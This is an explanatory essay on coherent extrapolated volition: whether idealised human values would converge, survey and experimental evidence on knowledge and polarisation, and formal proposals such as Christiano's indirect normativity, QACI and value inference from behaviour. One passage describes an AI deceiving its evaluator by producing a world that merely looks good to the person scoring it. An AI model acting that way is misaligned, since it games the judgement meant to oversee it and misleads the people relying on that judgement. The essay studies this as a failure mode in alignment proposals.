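If there are no moral facts, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for different people to reach exactly the same view. Two people who both became classical utilitarians could still disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these "free parameters". Idealisation also has free parameters, such as how to resolve contradictions in your preferences, how much to trust intuitions compared with simple theories, and how far you are willing to move from your present views.

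If two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such choices, and the chances were independent, they would agree on all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With fifty choices, the figure would be about 0.5%. The chances would not be independent, since someone who shares your view of happiness probably shares your view of the best experiences too. And as the example of pleasure and contact with reality showed, a disagreement may leave either side only slightly worse off. Still, the number of choices makes exact agreement unlikely unless something makes people choose alike.

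MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the popular middle position, on which humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, is less plausible than it looks. They think shared human preferences are too weak to settle so many choices. Convergence would have to come from something about the world, such as much better arguments for one moral view, and that might lead aliens to converge too. This is a good objection to the hope that humanity agrees about the best possible future. It is a weaker objection to agreement on simpler matters, where similar bodies and fears may be enough.

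### What if most people stay selfish?

Even people who agreed about what is good might not care much about it. Carlsmith points out that many people want pleasure, status and success mainly for themselves, their families and their communities. Complete egoists would be like the two parents with one dose of medicine, except that they wouldn't care about each other enough to moderate the conflict.

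Removing scarcity may not be enough to make people's values converge. A second fine house adds less than the first, so very rich people might spend most of what they have left on others, but Forethought's essay gives some reasons to doubt this. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return they could spend $800 billion a year without getting any poorer, but they give away about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income. Some selfish desires may also never run out. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxies than his rival has. The billionaires are only weak evidence, since they have not been through anything like the four conditions.

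Yudkowsky goes further and worries that only 20% of people might care about being nice. The figure is a hypothetical, not an estimate, but it is hard to rule out using the historical record. A fifth of humanity could be responsible for all the famous acts of kindness, and history books rarely record what everyone else cared about.

Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting for their own misery, but not from voting to rewrite the initial dynamic so that it counted only them. They might also make sure that the remaining 20% grew up selfish. That would eliminate the disagreement, so an AI that measured only how well people's wishes agreed would treat it as a success.

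Yudkowsky refused to add a rule against such an outcome. Any rule would make the procedure more complicated and more likely to contain an error. It might also exclude an outcome that was better than it looked. And if the programmers adjusted CEV until it gave the "right" result, they would be using their own judgement, so they might as well abandon CEV.

Christian Rovner, a reader who was uncomfortable with letting a majority disenfranchise everyone else, pressed Yudkowsky on this. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could learn of an inalienable right only from the people who believed in it, and asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's belief in such a right to have power over him if he did not share it. Rovner said the minority should have power over themselves but not over him. Yudkowsky replied that this would already impose a libertarian arrangement on everybody.

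Yudkowsky thought that writing a bill of rights into the first procedure would amount to taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. He guessed that humanity would put a bill of rights into whatever replaced the first procedure. He also thought that unaltered CEV might extrapolate far enough to reach a kinder humanity, in which case programmers who had interfered would be ashamed of having done so for nothing. He would let the programmers switch the AI off beforehand, but not steer it.

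This position is consistent. If Yudkowsky may correct the result because it is selfish, the al-Qaeda programmers he imagined may correct it because it lacks faith. But Yudkowsky had already favoured kindness in his design by wanting the extrapolation to include social influences that make people nicer. Choosing a fair procedure is different from altering it because you dislike its result, but the difference is less clear when the designer chooses the procedure partly because he expects a kind result.

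Yudkowsky's restraint would also leave those who get no vote exposed to other people's moral mistakes, even though it would protect them from his own. If the majority allowed people to torture the beings they created, the victims would have had no say, because they would not yet exist when the AI counted everyone's wishes.

### Different goods and different owners

Selfish people can agree about what is good and still want incompatible things. Suppose two brothers agree that a field is the perfect place for a house, and each wants to live there himself. They have the same idea of a good thing, but only one of them can have it. Now suppose instead that Fred wants to keep the field as a meadow for everyone, and Steve wants to build a school there. They disagree about what would be best, and would still disagree if neither of them ever meant to use the field.

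Knowing more could settle the first dispute if it rests on a mistake. Steve might learn that the field is too wet to build on, or that most of the children live across the river. But if the field is as good as both sides think, learning more about it may only make them keener. Knowledge can also change what a selfish person tries to get, as when a brother learns that the house would make him lonely, but it doesn't by itself make him care who gets the house.

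Thinking faster could help Steve find a better site for the school. It could help the brothers find a deal, perhaps one in which one takes the field and the other the fishing boat, though each would still want the best for himself. It could also expose a bad argument. If the elder brother claims the field because he is the elder, he can ask whether he would accept this rule if he were the younger. If he just says "I want it", he isn't claiming to deserve the field, so there may be no inconsistency.

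Becoming more the people they wished they were could affect the brothers most directly, if they are ashamed of their greed. But people's ideals often favour those close to them. Many parents wish they were more devoted to their own children, and a more devoted parent would fight harder for the only dose of medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of reflection, the buyer might find no justification for favouring the partner over a stranger, but few of us would want to act on that conclusion. This condition could even widen the gap between Fred and Steve. If Fred aspires to live more simply and Steve to build great things, each may become surer of his own view about the field.

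Growing up farther together could change both kinds of conflict. Years of argument might give Fred and Steve a shared idea of what a village is for, although they could also end up leading rival parties. Living together might make each brother care about the other's happiness, so that he no longer minded who had the house. But affection usually grows between people who know each other, so the brothers might gladly share the field and still join forces to keep out a family from the next valley.

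## What happens when real people learn, reflect and deliberate?

Whether the brothers would come to care about the family from the next valley depends partly on how people change. No experiment can test this under Yudkowsky's four conditions, because nobody can give a person everything an AI knows or another fifty years of growing up. But social scientists have studied people who learned new facts, people who reason better than others, and people who met to discuss politics, and have followed the values of whole countries for four decades. These studies are weak substitutes for the conditions, but they are the best evidence we have.

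Most of these studies measure opinions about policies or facts, and an opinion can change while the values behind it stay the same, as with Fred and the boxes. People can also change their opinions without their views converging.

### Learning new facts

In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used surveys and randomised experiments to test whether particular facts affect Americans' political views, such as whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget went on foreign aid. In a randomised experiment, researchers tell a fact to one randomly chosen group and not to another, so they can attribute a later difference between the groups to the fact. Gilens concluded that ignorance of such facts leads many Americans to hold views they would not otherwise hold. He also found that tests of general political knowledge don't fully capture this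 effect, since people who know a lot about politics may still be wrong about a specific fact, such as the crime rate.

This supports the idea behind "knew more", but it doesn't follow that informed people would agree. Suppose two voters believe that crime is rising, and then learn that it has fallen for ten years. One may conclude that long prison sentences are working, and the other that the country no longer needs them.

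Political scientists have also tried to estimate what a whole population would think if it were well informed. They ask people for their opinions, test their political knowledge, and record characteristics such as income and occupation. They then estimate how opinions vary with knowledge among otherwise similar people, and predict what each person would say if they had scored high on the test.

A made-up example shows why the result can mislead us about agreement. Suppose 100 farmers and 100 townspeople are considering a dam. Among the farmers, 20 know a lot about it, and 30% of those support it, compared with 60% of the other 80. Among the townspeople, 60 know a lot about it, and 80% of those support it, compared with 50% of the other 40.

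| | Support now | Predicted support if everyone were informed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 54% | 30% |
| Townspeople | 68% | 80% |
| Everyone | 61% | 55% |

Overall support falls by only 6 points, but the gap between farmers and townspeople grows from 14 points to 50, which an AI that looked only at overall support would miss. The dam would flood the farmers' fields and bring electricity to the town, and many people had not known enough to recognise their own interests.

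The prediction also assumes that uninformed farmers would think like the informed ones if they learned as much. But perhaps the informed farmers studied the dam because they own land by the river, and farmers on the hills would support it however much they read. To rule this out, researchers have to teach people something and check whether their views change.

*Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Eran Amsalem and Michael Stagnaro, in which people received facts for and against gun control and a modest incentive to learn them. People were willing to learn facts that counted against their initial views, and those who learned more became more moderate. The change was still visible a month later.

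If two groups start at 2 and 8 on a scale of support for gun control and move to 3 and 7, the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 4. This is encouraging if we hope that knowledge brings people together, and the effect lasted a month, which is longer than one might expect. However, the researchers chose a balanced set of facts, which may have favoured moderate conclusions. An AI that knew everything relevant might find that most of the evidence favoured one side. It would then have no reason to give people equal numbers of facts for and against, and they might not end up in the middle. People can also become less certain about a gun law while caring just as much about being able to own a gun.

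### When educated people disagree more

Other evidence is less encouraging. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analysed Americans' answers to the nationally representative General Social Survey in 2006 and 2010. They examined whether political and religious identity made more difference to the answers of people with more education on each of six topics: stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution, climate change, nanotechnology and genetically modified food.

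Drummond and Fischhoff found that liberals and conservatives with more general education were further apart on stem cells, the Big Bang and evolution than those with less. Those who had studied more science were further apart on these topics and on climate change. Religious liberals and fundamentalists showed a broadly similar pattern on the first three topics. There was no such pattern for nanotechnology or genetically modified food. People argued about these too, but they had not become part of a larger conflict between political or religious groups.

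The estimate for evolution illustrates the size of the effect. The survey asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative". Each step towards the conservative end lowered the odds that someone accepted evolution, and among people who had taken science classes at both school and college, each step multiplied the odds by a further 0.764. Over six steps, that is 0.764⁶, or about 0.2, so the ratio of the odds for extreme liberals to the odds for extreme conservatives was about five times as large among people with more science education.

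*The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* describes an earlier American survey by Dan Kahan and colleagues that found a similar pattern for climate change. Scientific literacy on its own had little to do with how worried people were, but people who knew more were more divided along cultural and political lines.

These findings have several weaknesses. Drummond and Fischhoff's analysis of climate change used answers from only 141 people. Some of the questions were also poorly worded. The stem cell question asked in effect both whether the research was worthwhile and whether the government should pay for it, so a supporter of the research who disliked public spending had no good answer. The questions about evolution and the Big Bang did not separate what people believed from what they thought scientists believed, so a churchgoer with a biology degree might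 have given either her religious view or the answer she had learned in her degree.

More importantly, the survey didn't follow anyone as they became educated. Educated people differ from others in many ways, and Drummond and Fischhoff leave open whether education causes the wider gap. They also had short tests of knowledge about the polar regions and nanotechnology. These tests are closer than a degree to what Yudkowsky means by knowing more. People who did well on them were no more divided than people who did badly.

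Idealised people would not necessarily disagree about evolution, even if education drives real people apart on it. Whether humans evolved is a question of fact, and on Arbital's version of the conditions everyone would know the answer. The findings are more relevant to how people use true information when they have only some of it. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be better at defending the conclusions they like, or that their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge. They may also be more likely to know which answer their political or religious community expects.

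The four conditions would affect these causes differently. Someone who knew everything relevant could hardly be overconfident about it. But a more intelligent person could be even better at defending a favourite conclusion, and growing up with others might strengthen their community's expectations. Anders shows what could go wrong. He hears about the robberies while he still resents the people from the far bank, and uses this true fact to justify his resentment.

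### Do better reasoners agree?

Four of Drummond and Fischhoff's six topics were already well-known political or religious controversies. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023), Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres suspected that researchers had drawn general conclusions from a few exceptional topics. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 scientific and pseudoscientific claims, on topics from nuclear power to essential oils. A separate group had judged all 17 claims politically divisive, but Democrats and Republicans gave very similar answers on most of them.

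Pennycook and colleagues also measured how well people reasoned. Some questions were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Others asked whether people should change their minds when the evidence goes against them. The researchers also asked people how profound they found randomly generated nonsense, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". They combined the results into a single score and calculated its correlation with accepting the scientific view. The table gives these correlations for four of the topics. A positive number means that better reasoners were more likely to accept the scientific view, and zero means that they were no more or less likely to.

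| Subject | Democrats, sample of 691 | Republicans, sample of 691 | Democrats, sample of 1,018 | Republicans, sample of 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |

On vaccines and genetically modified food, better reasoners in both parties were more likely to accept the scientific view. Across 17 subjects, two parties and two samples, better reasoning was associated with the scientific view in 40 of 68 correlations and with the opposite view in 6, with no clear association in the other 22. It was associated with opposite views in the two parties on only three subjects (global warming, evolution and the Big Bang), and only in the larger sample. Nearly half the people in that sample had failed at least one attention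 check. The researchers had planned to exclude them but kept them because there were so many, and report that the correlations were very similar either way.

Pennycook and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that clever people use their intelligence to defend their party's position. In two experiments, they also asked people to judge arguments about climate change in a partisan way, and better reasoners were, if anything, less polarised. This gives some support to the hope that thinking better leads people towards the truth.

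However, two parties can move apart even if neither moves away from the truth. In the smaller sample, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to accept global warming. Democrats who reasoned better were more likely to accept it, but reasoning made no difference among Republicans, so the best reasoners in the two parties would be further apart than the worst. The parties' roles were reversed on a question about sexism and the gender pay gap. Republicans were more likely to give the answer that the researchers classed as scientific, and better reasoning went with that answer only among Republicans. To judge whether idealised people would agree, we need to know the size of the gap as well as the direction in which each side moves.

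People who reason well may also differ from others in their schooling and in whom they trust, so we can't tell from these correlations what would happen if the same person thought for longer. Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, came closer to testing this in a study summarised in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*. They studied what makes people less likely to adopt an opinion simply because their party holds it. Clear information about the policy helped, but encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference.

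This is a very weak test of "thought faster", since asking someone to think harder doesn't give them a better brain or another year. People with nothing new to think about may also just go over the same reasons again. Yudkowsky's banana example is different because the person already has all the ropes and sticks they need. Someone who has only heard which party supports a tax can think about it all week without learning what the tax would do.

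Information without enough ability to use it may not help either. In *Informed or Overwhelmed?*, Panish (2025) found that among people with low cognitive ability, those who consumed more political information had less stable and less consistent opinions, mainly on technical issues. The information may have overwhelmed them, or they may have followed more news because they were already confused. If information was the cause, giving a person more knowledge before improving their thinking could increase what Yudkowsky calls muddle. This is a practical reason for an AI to apply the two conditions together, or at least to give Fred his million facts gradually.

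Reading evidence can also push people's views further apart. *Contested science* examined how people's beliefs changed after they saw evidence about climate change and nanotechnology. On climate change, 11.9% moved to a more extreme version of their initial view, and on nanotechnology 8.76% did. The people who did so on climate change had started from across the full range of views, while almost all of those who did so on nanotechnology had started with a strong belief in its benefits.

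Most people did not become more extreme, and people with better insight into how they interpreted evidence were less likely to do so. This insight resembles what Arbital means by knowing ourselves perfectly. But becoming more extreme is sometimes right. If the evidence strongly supports what Steve already thinks, he should become surer of it, and he would then be further from Fred until Fred understood the same evidence.

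None of these studies is about moral reflection, which "thought faster" would have to affect in order to change people's values. Moral philosophers have probably done the most of it. After careers of considering one another's arguments, they still disagree about whether the consequences of an act are all that matters, whether some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and whether we should start instead from what makes a person good. This is some evidence that thinking for longer is not enough to make people's values converge. But it's hard to know how strong this evidence is, because philosophers make their names by defending distinctive positions, and a career is short compared with what an AI could simulate. Philosophers who disagree about the right theory may also agree about almost all everyday decisions.

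### Agreeing after a conversation

In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers ask a random sample of people for their opinions on an issue and then bring them together to discuss it. The participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts. The researchers then ask the participants for their opinions again.

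Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared deliberative polling with the statistical method of estimating informed opinion, using the same people for both. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion on a range of prominent policies. The advantage of a deliberative poll is that it actually informs people, so nobody has to guess how they would respond.

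A deliberative poll also comes closer to CEV than any other method here, since it gives people facts, time and company at once. But we can't tell which of the three changed their minds. If Ruth attended one about prisons, she might change her mind because of a figure in the briefing paper, because the former burglar in her group was funny and kind, or because she didn't want to look spiteful in front of him. A change made for that last reason might fade once she got home. Someone also has to write the briefing paper and decide who sits at her table, and an AI would have to make similar decisions, on a larger scale, about thirty years of her life.

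People can also agree on a statement without coming to share values. Suppose Fred and Steve spend a weekend discussing the goats with a skilful mediator, who drafts statements until they find one they both like. They sign the sentence "Our village should honour its traditions and treat animals with respect." Both might rate their agreement at 9 out of 10. Yet Fred could think it means the village should stop killing goats, while Steve thinks it means killing them quickly.

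The mediator could make the statement more precise, so that it allowed one goat to be killed a year instead of ten. If both still signed, they would have agreed about what to do. But Fred might have accepted one death only because he expected ten otherwise, and Steve might have given up nine goats only to keep the peace. We could find out whether either had changed his values by asking each privately what he would choose if the other had no say. If Fred would still save every goat and Steve would still kill all ten, they have made a good compromise without changing what they want.

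We could also underestimate the effect of such conversations. Fred might leave wanting what he wanted before, but with a new concern for what the feast means to Steve. Asking him about goats wouldn't reveal this, although after another thirty years it might matter more than anything else he learned that weekend. Studies that survey people once before a discussion and once after are not good at measuring changes this slow.

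### Values in a more connected world

We can study slower changes by looking at whole countries. Over the past forty years, people around the world have traded, travelled and watched the same films much more than their grandparents did, and many scholars expected their values to become more alike as a result. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022.

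The study used 40 questions asked in every round of the survey, about matters such as religion, divorce and what children should learn. It put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged each country's answers to each question, and measured how widely these averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, which means that countries became less alike on most of them.

The average change was small, with the typical country moving away from the middle of the world's answers by about 0.003 per round, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. But the change was much larger for questions about personal freedom and obedience. The spread of opinion on whether something is ever justifiable increased by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia. Divorce, suicide, abortion and the importance of obedience in children were also among the seven questions on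 which countries diverged most.

For example, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child in their countries' first surveys. In the most recent surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. Most of the divergence came from high-income Western countries, which became much more tolerant of individual choices while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed roughly the same.

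Other countries may be heading the same way more slowly. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half even though both moved in the same direction. Suppose that acceptance of divorce rises from 20% to 80% in one country between 1980 and 2010, and that another country goes through the same change thirty years later. The gap grows to 60 points by 2010, then closes by 2040. A survey that stopped in 2022 would show that the two countries had diverged since 1980.

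The data offer some support for this, because the divergence slowed. Among the 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. However, a delay can't explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more while Australians came to value it less. Growing richer also hasn't had the same effect everywhere. Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes per person in 2000, and both had roughly doubled them by 2020.

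Countries also moved closer together on some questions. The share of people who thought it important for children to learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada. The gap shrank from 34 points to 5 over the same two decades in which they moved apart on homosexuality.

Jackson and Medvedev found that countries close to each other increasingly had similar values, which is the result most relevant to "grown up farther together". They estimated the strength of the link between proximity and similar values at 0.16 in the first round of the survey, which covered only 11 of the countries, and at 0.35 in the last. Countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values, even when the researchers allowed for wealth and distance. So values became more alike within regions while they moved apart across the world.

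Countries whose citizens agreed more with each other also tended to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians increasingly agree among themselves that divorce and abortion are acceptable, while people in China and Ghana increasingly agree among themselves about other values. An AI that extrapolated each country separately might find a great deal of agreement inside each one, but this wouldn't show that humanity as a whole would agree.

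Still, living in a connected world is different from growing up together. A Pakistani farmer who buys a Chinese telephone hasn't spent fifty years in conversation with Australians, and a government may respond to foreign influence by promoting its own traditions. Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link between how globalised a country was and how unusual its values were. Their study counts against the idea that contact alone makes people agree. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if people also had the other three conditions, or if they met as friends rather than as customers and rivals.

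### Which disagreements shrink?

There seems to be no good study of what happens when people become more the people they wished they were. Such a study would need volunteers who wanted to lose a trait such as spite, and a treatment that reliably reduced it. Researchers could treat some of the volunteers first and see whether their views about prisons, for example, came to differ from the views of those still waiting. People do enter therapy or join a monastery to change their characters, but they choose what to change and whose company to keep, so we can't tell what the change of character did by itself. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because Yudkowsky relies on the wish to be better to weaken hatreds that might survive more knowledge and thought.

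The effect of the other conditions seems to depend heavily on whether people already associate an answer with a group they belong to. In a study by Pennycook and colleagues, better reasoners in both American parties were more likely to accept vaccines and genetically modified food. On evolution and global warming, better reasoning was linked to acceptance more strongly in one party than in the other, or even to a wider gap between the parties. There is a great deal of evidence on all four subjects, so a lack of evidence can't explain the difference.

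Even on gun control, one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, people became more moderate when they had balanced facts and a reason to learn them. This suggests that group loyalty often works by keeping people from looking carefully at the other side's facts. If so, an extrapolation that made sure everyone understood those facts could settle many arguments that now look hopeless.

Learning more would probably do less to reduce disagreement on the questions where countries have moved furthest apart. Some disagreement about divorce rests on beliefs about what happens to the children, and better evidence could reduce it. But a Pakistani and an Australian could accept all the same evidence about children and still disagree about how much a daughter owes her parents. Hardly any of the studies tested whether learning or thinking changes how people answer a question like that, and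 none found that it does.

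## How could the conditions be defined precisely or approximated?

We might be able to define what a Pakistani father would think about his daughter's duties after another fifty years of growing up, even though no survey could measure it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about giving human values to an AI, explains the appeal of defining values indirectly by using the number of primes below 2^(2^100) as an example. Nobody will ever count these primes, but their number is definite and mathematicians can estimate it. If we could define a person's extrapolated volition as exactly, an AI would have a definite answer to estimate, even if it could never do the full calculation.

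The upgrades Yudkowsky described, such as a year of thinking or fifty years of growing up, partly define the conditions. But they leave open what counts as a model of Fred, how to make each change, and which of the things he says at the end to treat as his answer. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to teach a generally intelligent AI to do all this rather than write it as an ordinary computer program, which he thought "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The programmers would still need to know what to teach the AI.

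### What decision theory supplies

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has an exact account of one of the conditions, knowing more. Suppose Fred thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a diamond is in box A and a 0.3 chance that it is in box B, and the diamond is worth 1 to him. If he chooses a box now, he should take box A, which has an expected value of 0.7. If he first learns where the diamond is, he is certain to get it, so the information is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 to him.

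In general, let P(s) be the probability of each possible state of the world s, and u(a, s) the value of taking action a in that state. The value of learning the state before you act is

Σ P(s) max u(a, s) − max Σ P(s) u(a, s),

where each sum runs over the states and each maximum over the actions. In the first term Fred learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second he has to pick one action for all the states together. If the information is free, its value can't be negative, because he could always ignore it and do what he would have done anyway.

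The same method works for partial knowledge. Suppose a friend has looked in the boxes, but her memory is right only 90% of the time. If Fred follows her advice, he gets the diamond 90% of the time, so her advice is worth 0.2. If her memory were right only 60% of the time, her advice would be worth nothing, because Fred would still think box A more likely and take it even if she said "B".

This could help with the million facts that Fred can't think about at once. An AI could rank them by how much they would improve his choices and tell him the most valuable first. But it would have to measure the improvement by what Fred wants now. If he doesn't currently care about goats, the fact that goats feel pain has no value to him, because it wouldn't change which action he thinks best. Yet hearing it might make him start to care. So the ranking would put the facts most likely to change his values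 near the bottom.

The calculation works for the boxes because only Fred's probabilities change, while his utilities, the numbers representing how much he values each outcome, stay fixed. Thinking for longer is already a problem for the theory, because its simplest version assumes that Fred has drawn every conclusion that follows from what he knows, so he would gain nothing from another week of thought. You can fix this by treating a week of thought as a way of learning which plan is best, and the person with the ropes and the teddy bear fits that description well. Someone who gives up revenge after a long talk about feuds doesn't fit it if the talk changed how much he valued revenge.

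A change of character alters the utilities directly. Suppose Ruth, the shopkeeper, values harsh prisons at 5 and mild ones at 3. After she loses her spite, she values harsh prisons at 1 and mild ones at 4. Her country then switches from harsh prisons to mild ones. By her old values she has lost 2, and by her new values she has gained 3. We can't subtract the loss from the gain to tell whether the switch was good for her, because the two sets of numbers have no common unit. If we multiplied all the new numbers by ten, they would still describe the same preferences.

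We could instead count Ruth's present wish to be less spiteful as one of the things she values. If losing her spite is worth more than 2 to her now, the change is worth making by her own present standard, even though she will end up with prisons she currently dislikes. This neatly states what Yudkowsky had in mind for Fred's hatred. However, someone would have to measure how strong that wish is, and this approach covers only the changes she already wants, giving no value to the new concerns she might pick up over thirty years among other people.

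### One person thinking for centuries

Another approach is to describe the conditions for reflection and let a person in those conditions work out the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls plans of this kind indirect normativity, because the designer gives the AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that met a "not terrible" standard, meaning it wouldn't obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restriction. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

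The proposal has four steps:

1. Record how a person responds to what they see and hear, and take the simplest mathematical model that fits the record.
2. Imagine this model in an environment where the person can reflect for centuries on what is good, with a computer to help.
3. Let U be the utility function that the person produces at the end.
4. Have the AI choose whatever action leads to the highest expected U.

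The AI estimates what the person would conclude, as a mathematician estimates the number of primes, so nobody has to run the second step. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes the same idea as a formula, in which U(w) is how good I would judge a world w to be "after an idealized process of reflection". It adds that the AI also needs to know what "if I did this" means when it compares actions. Decision theorists still dispute this, and the article argues that we can leave it to the AI too.

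The first step may not produce an accurate model of Fred, because any finite record of his behaviour fits many models. Models that match everything he did last month may still differ in what they predict he would say after three hundred years, and the simplest of them might not continue to behave like a human being. But the rest of the proposal doesn't depend on this way of making a model, so a better method could replace it.

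*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects more generally that choices about the model are choices about ethics. Its author finds that hunger makes him less charitable and a worse reasoner, so perhaps the person in the model shouldn't get hungry. But our sympathy for others seems to depend partly on our own ability to suffer, and someone who had not been hungry for three centuries might stop caring about famine. The model could let the person get hungry but postpone any decisions until they had eaten. That may be a sensible compromise, but an engineer who chose it would be deciding what good moral judgement requires. The post raises similar questions about whose brain to use and how long to run the process, and observes that people have no intuitions about the running time, even though they have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years.

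This seems right, though it doesn't show that every such choice makes a difference. The AI could estimate the result for a person who gets hungry and for one who doesn't, for two centuries and for ten, and see how much U changes. If U hardly changed, we wouldn't need to worry about these choices. If it changed a lot, we would learn that this person has no definite volition on the matter, as with Anders, whose view of the ban depended on the order of his lessons.

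The AI might also deceive the person. In some versions of the proposal, the person's final output is just a score for how well the world has gone, and to give it they have to work out what the AI did. The AI then has a reason to produce a world that looks wonderful to that person, whether or not it is. A powerful AI would search through an enormous number of possible worlds, so it might find one that was very deceptive to someone who inspected it. The person could guard against this by deciding how to judge worlds before looking at anything the AI had done, but they would still have to judge the AI's world at some point.

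Critics can already list other ways the deliberation might fail, such as the person becoming twisted after centuries in a strange environment. If we would reject the result in those cases, then "whatever the person concludes" can't be what we mean by good. A defender can reply that the person inside can think of the same failures and has centuries to guard against them. This is a good reply for failures the person can notice, but someone who has slowly become a fanatic is unlikely to notice the change and probably won't ask for help.

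Of the four conditions, Christiano's proposal captures "thought faster" best. The person knows more only if the environment contains the relevant facts or they can work them out with the computer. They become more the person they wished they were only if they decide to, as in Arbital's list of three conditions. Unless they use the computer to create a society, they reflect alone, in something close to Yudkowsky's padded cell. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* prefers CEV partly because it gives no single philosopher the final word.

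### Many short turns

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), also relies on a person's answers but needs only a short stretch of that person's life. Some posts listed in *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* treat it as a way to implement CEV or a "long reflection", a period in which people think carefully before deciding what to do with the future.

Suppose Ruth saves a question in a computer file on Monday morning, thinks about it all day, and saves her answer in another file that evening. The AI then considers what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes how to make this precise. A mathematical function splits the world into a piece of data, in this case Ruth's question, and everything else. It also provides a way to find the corresponding piece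 in other possible worlds and replace it with a different one. The AI can then insert a new question, work out how that Monday would have gone, and read the new answer.

The split could go wrong, since nothing in the mathematics specifies what a file is. According to the sketch, the function will return garbage in the immense majority of cases, but the hope is that it works often enough for the good cases to outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson later wrote out the whole goal in mathematical notation for the research group Orthogonal, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

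One day isn't long enough to decide what an AI should do with the world, so Ruth can use her answer to request another turn. In the second turn, she might be asked, "Here are your notes from last time. What next?" Each turn begins on the same Monday morning, and 36,500 turns would give her a century of thought. At the end she would give a utility function, or a description of what the AI should maximise.

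However, Ruth would spend the century repeating the same day. She wakes up each time with no memory of the earlier turns and has to rely on her notes. If there were a 0.1% chance of a serious misunderstanding each time she read them, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand turns would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. She could reduce the risk by having several versions of herself check each set of notes. More importantly for CEV, she doesn't grow from one turn to the next. Someone who spends a century trying to become less spiteful might succeed, but Ruth is exactly as spiteful at the start of the last turn as at the start of the first. She can read that she ought to let go of her anger, and perhaps be persuaded, but she has only a day to do it.

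QACI therefore gives people more time to think while leaving most of their character as it was. This may be an advantage if you fear that long reflection will twist them, but it's a serious omission if you think, as Yudkowsky does, that we need to extrapolate people's growth. Ruth could use her answer to ask for a different process, such as a simulation of fifty years spent with other people. She would then have to design it, including whom she meets and for how long, which Yudkowsky left open.

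### Why watching people isn't enough

Christiano's proposal and QACI both rely on asking people what they value. An AI might instead try to infer people's values from everything they do. This approach faces a mathematical obstacle, although it looks easier because behaviour is far more plentiful than careful reflection.

Fred's behaviour depends on what he wants, represented by a reward function R, and on how he turns his wants into actions, represented by a planner p. His behaviour is then p(R), and that is all we can see. Suppose Fred reaches for box A, and we know he believes the diamond is there. He may want the diamond and be choosing sensibly. He may instead want to avoid the diamond but have a planner that always picks the worst action by his own standards. Or he may want nothing in particular and reach for whatever is on his left.

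More observations of Fred's behaviour won't settle what he wants. If p always picks the action with the highest reward and q always picks the one with the lowest, then q(−R) = p(R) for every reward function R. So a Fred who wants the opposite of what we thought, and always picks the worst action for getting it, behaves exactly like the ordinary Fred in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either, since the explanation with reversed wants is only two minus signs longer. An explanation on which Fred has no wants could be shorter than both.

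Nobody believes the perverse explanation, because we all assume that people usually want what they try to get, that they mostly succeed at simple tasks, and that pain is bad for them. But we can't infer these assumptions from behaviour alone, and they become less certain where they matter most. Someone who keeps smoking may want cigarettes more than health, or may want health more but give in to temptation. Someone who never visits his mother may not love her, or may just be putting it off.

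An AI has to separate a person's wants from their planning to apply "thought faster", because the condition should correct how Fred pursues his wants without replacing them. If the AI accepted the perverse explanation and then improved his planning, it would give him an empty box. If it mistook the smoker's cravings for considered wants, it would help him smoke more efficiently.

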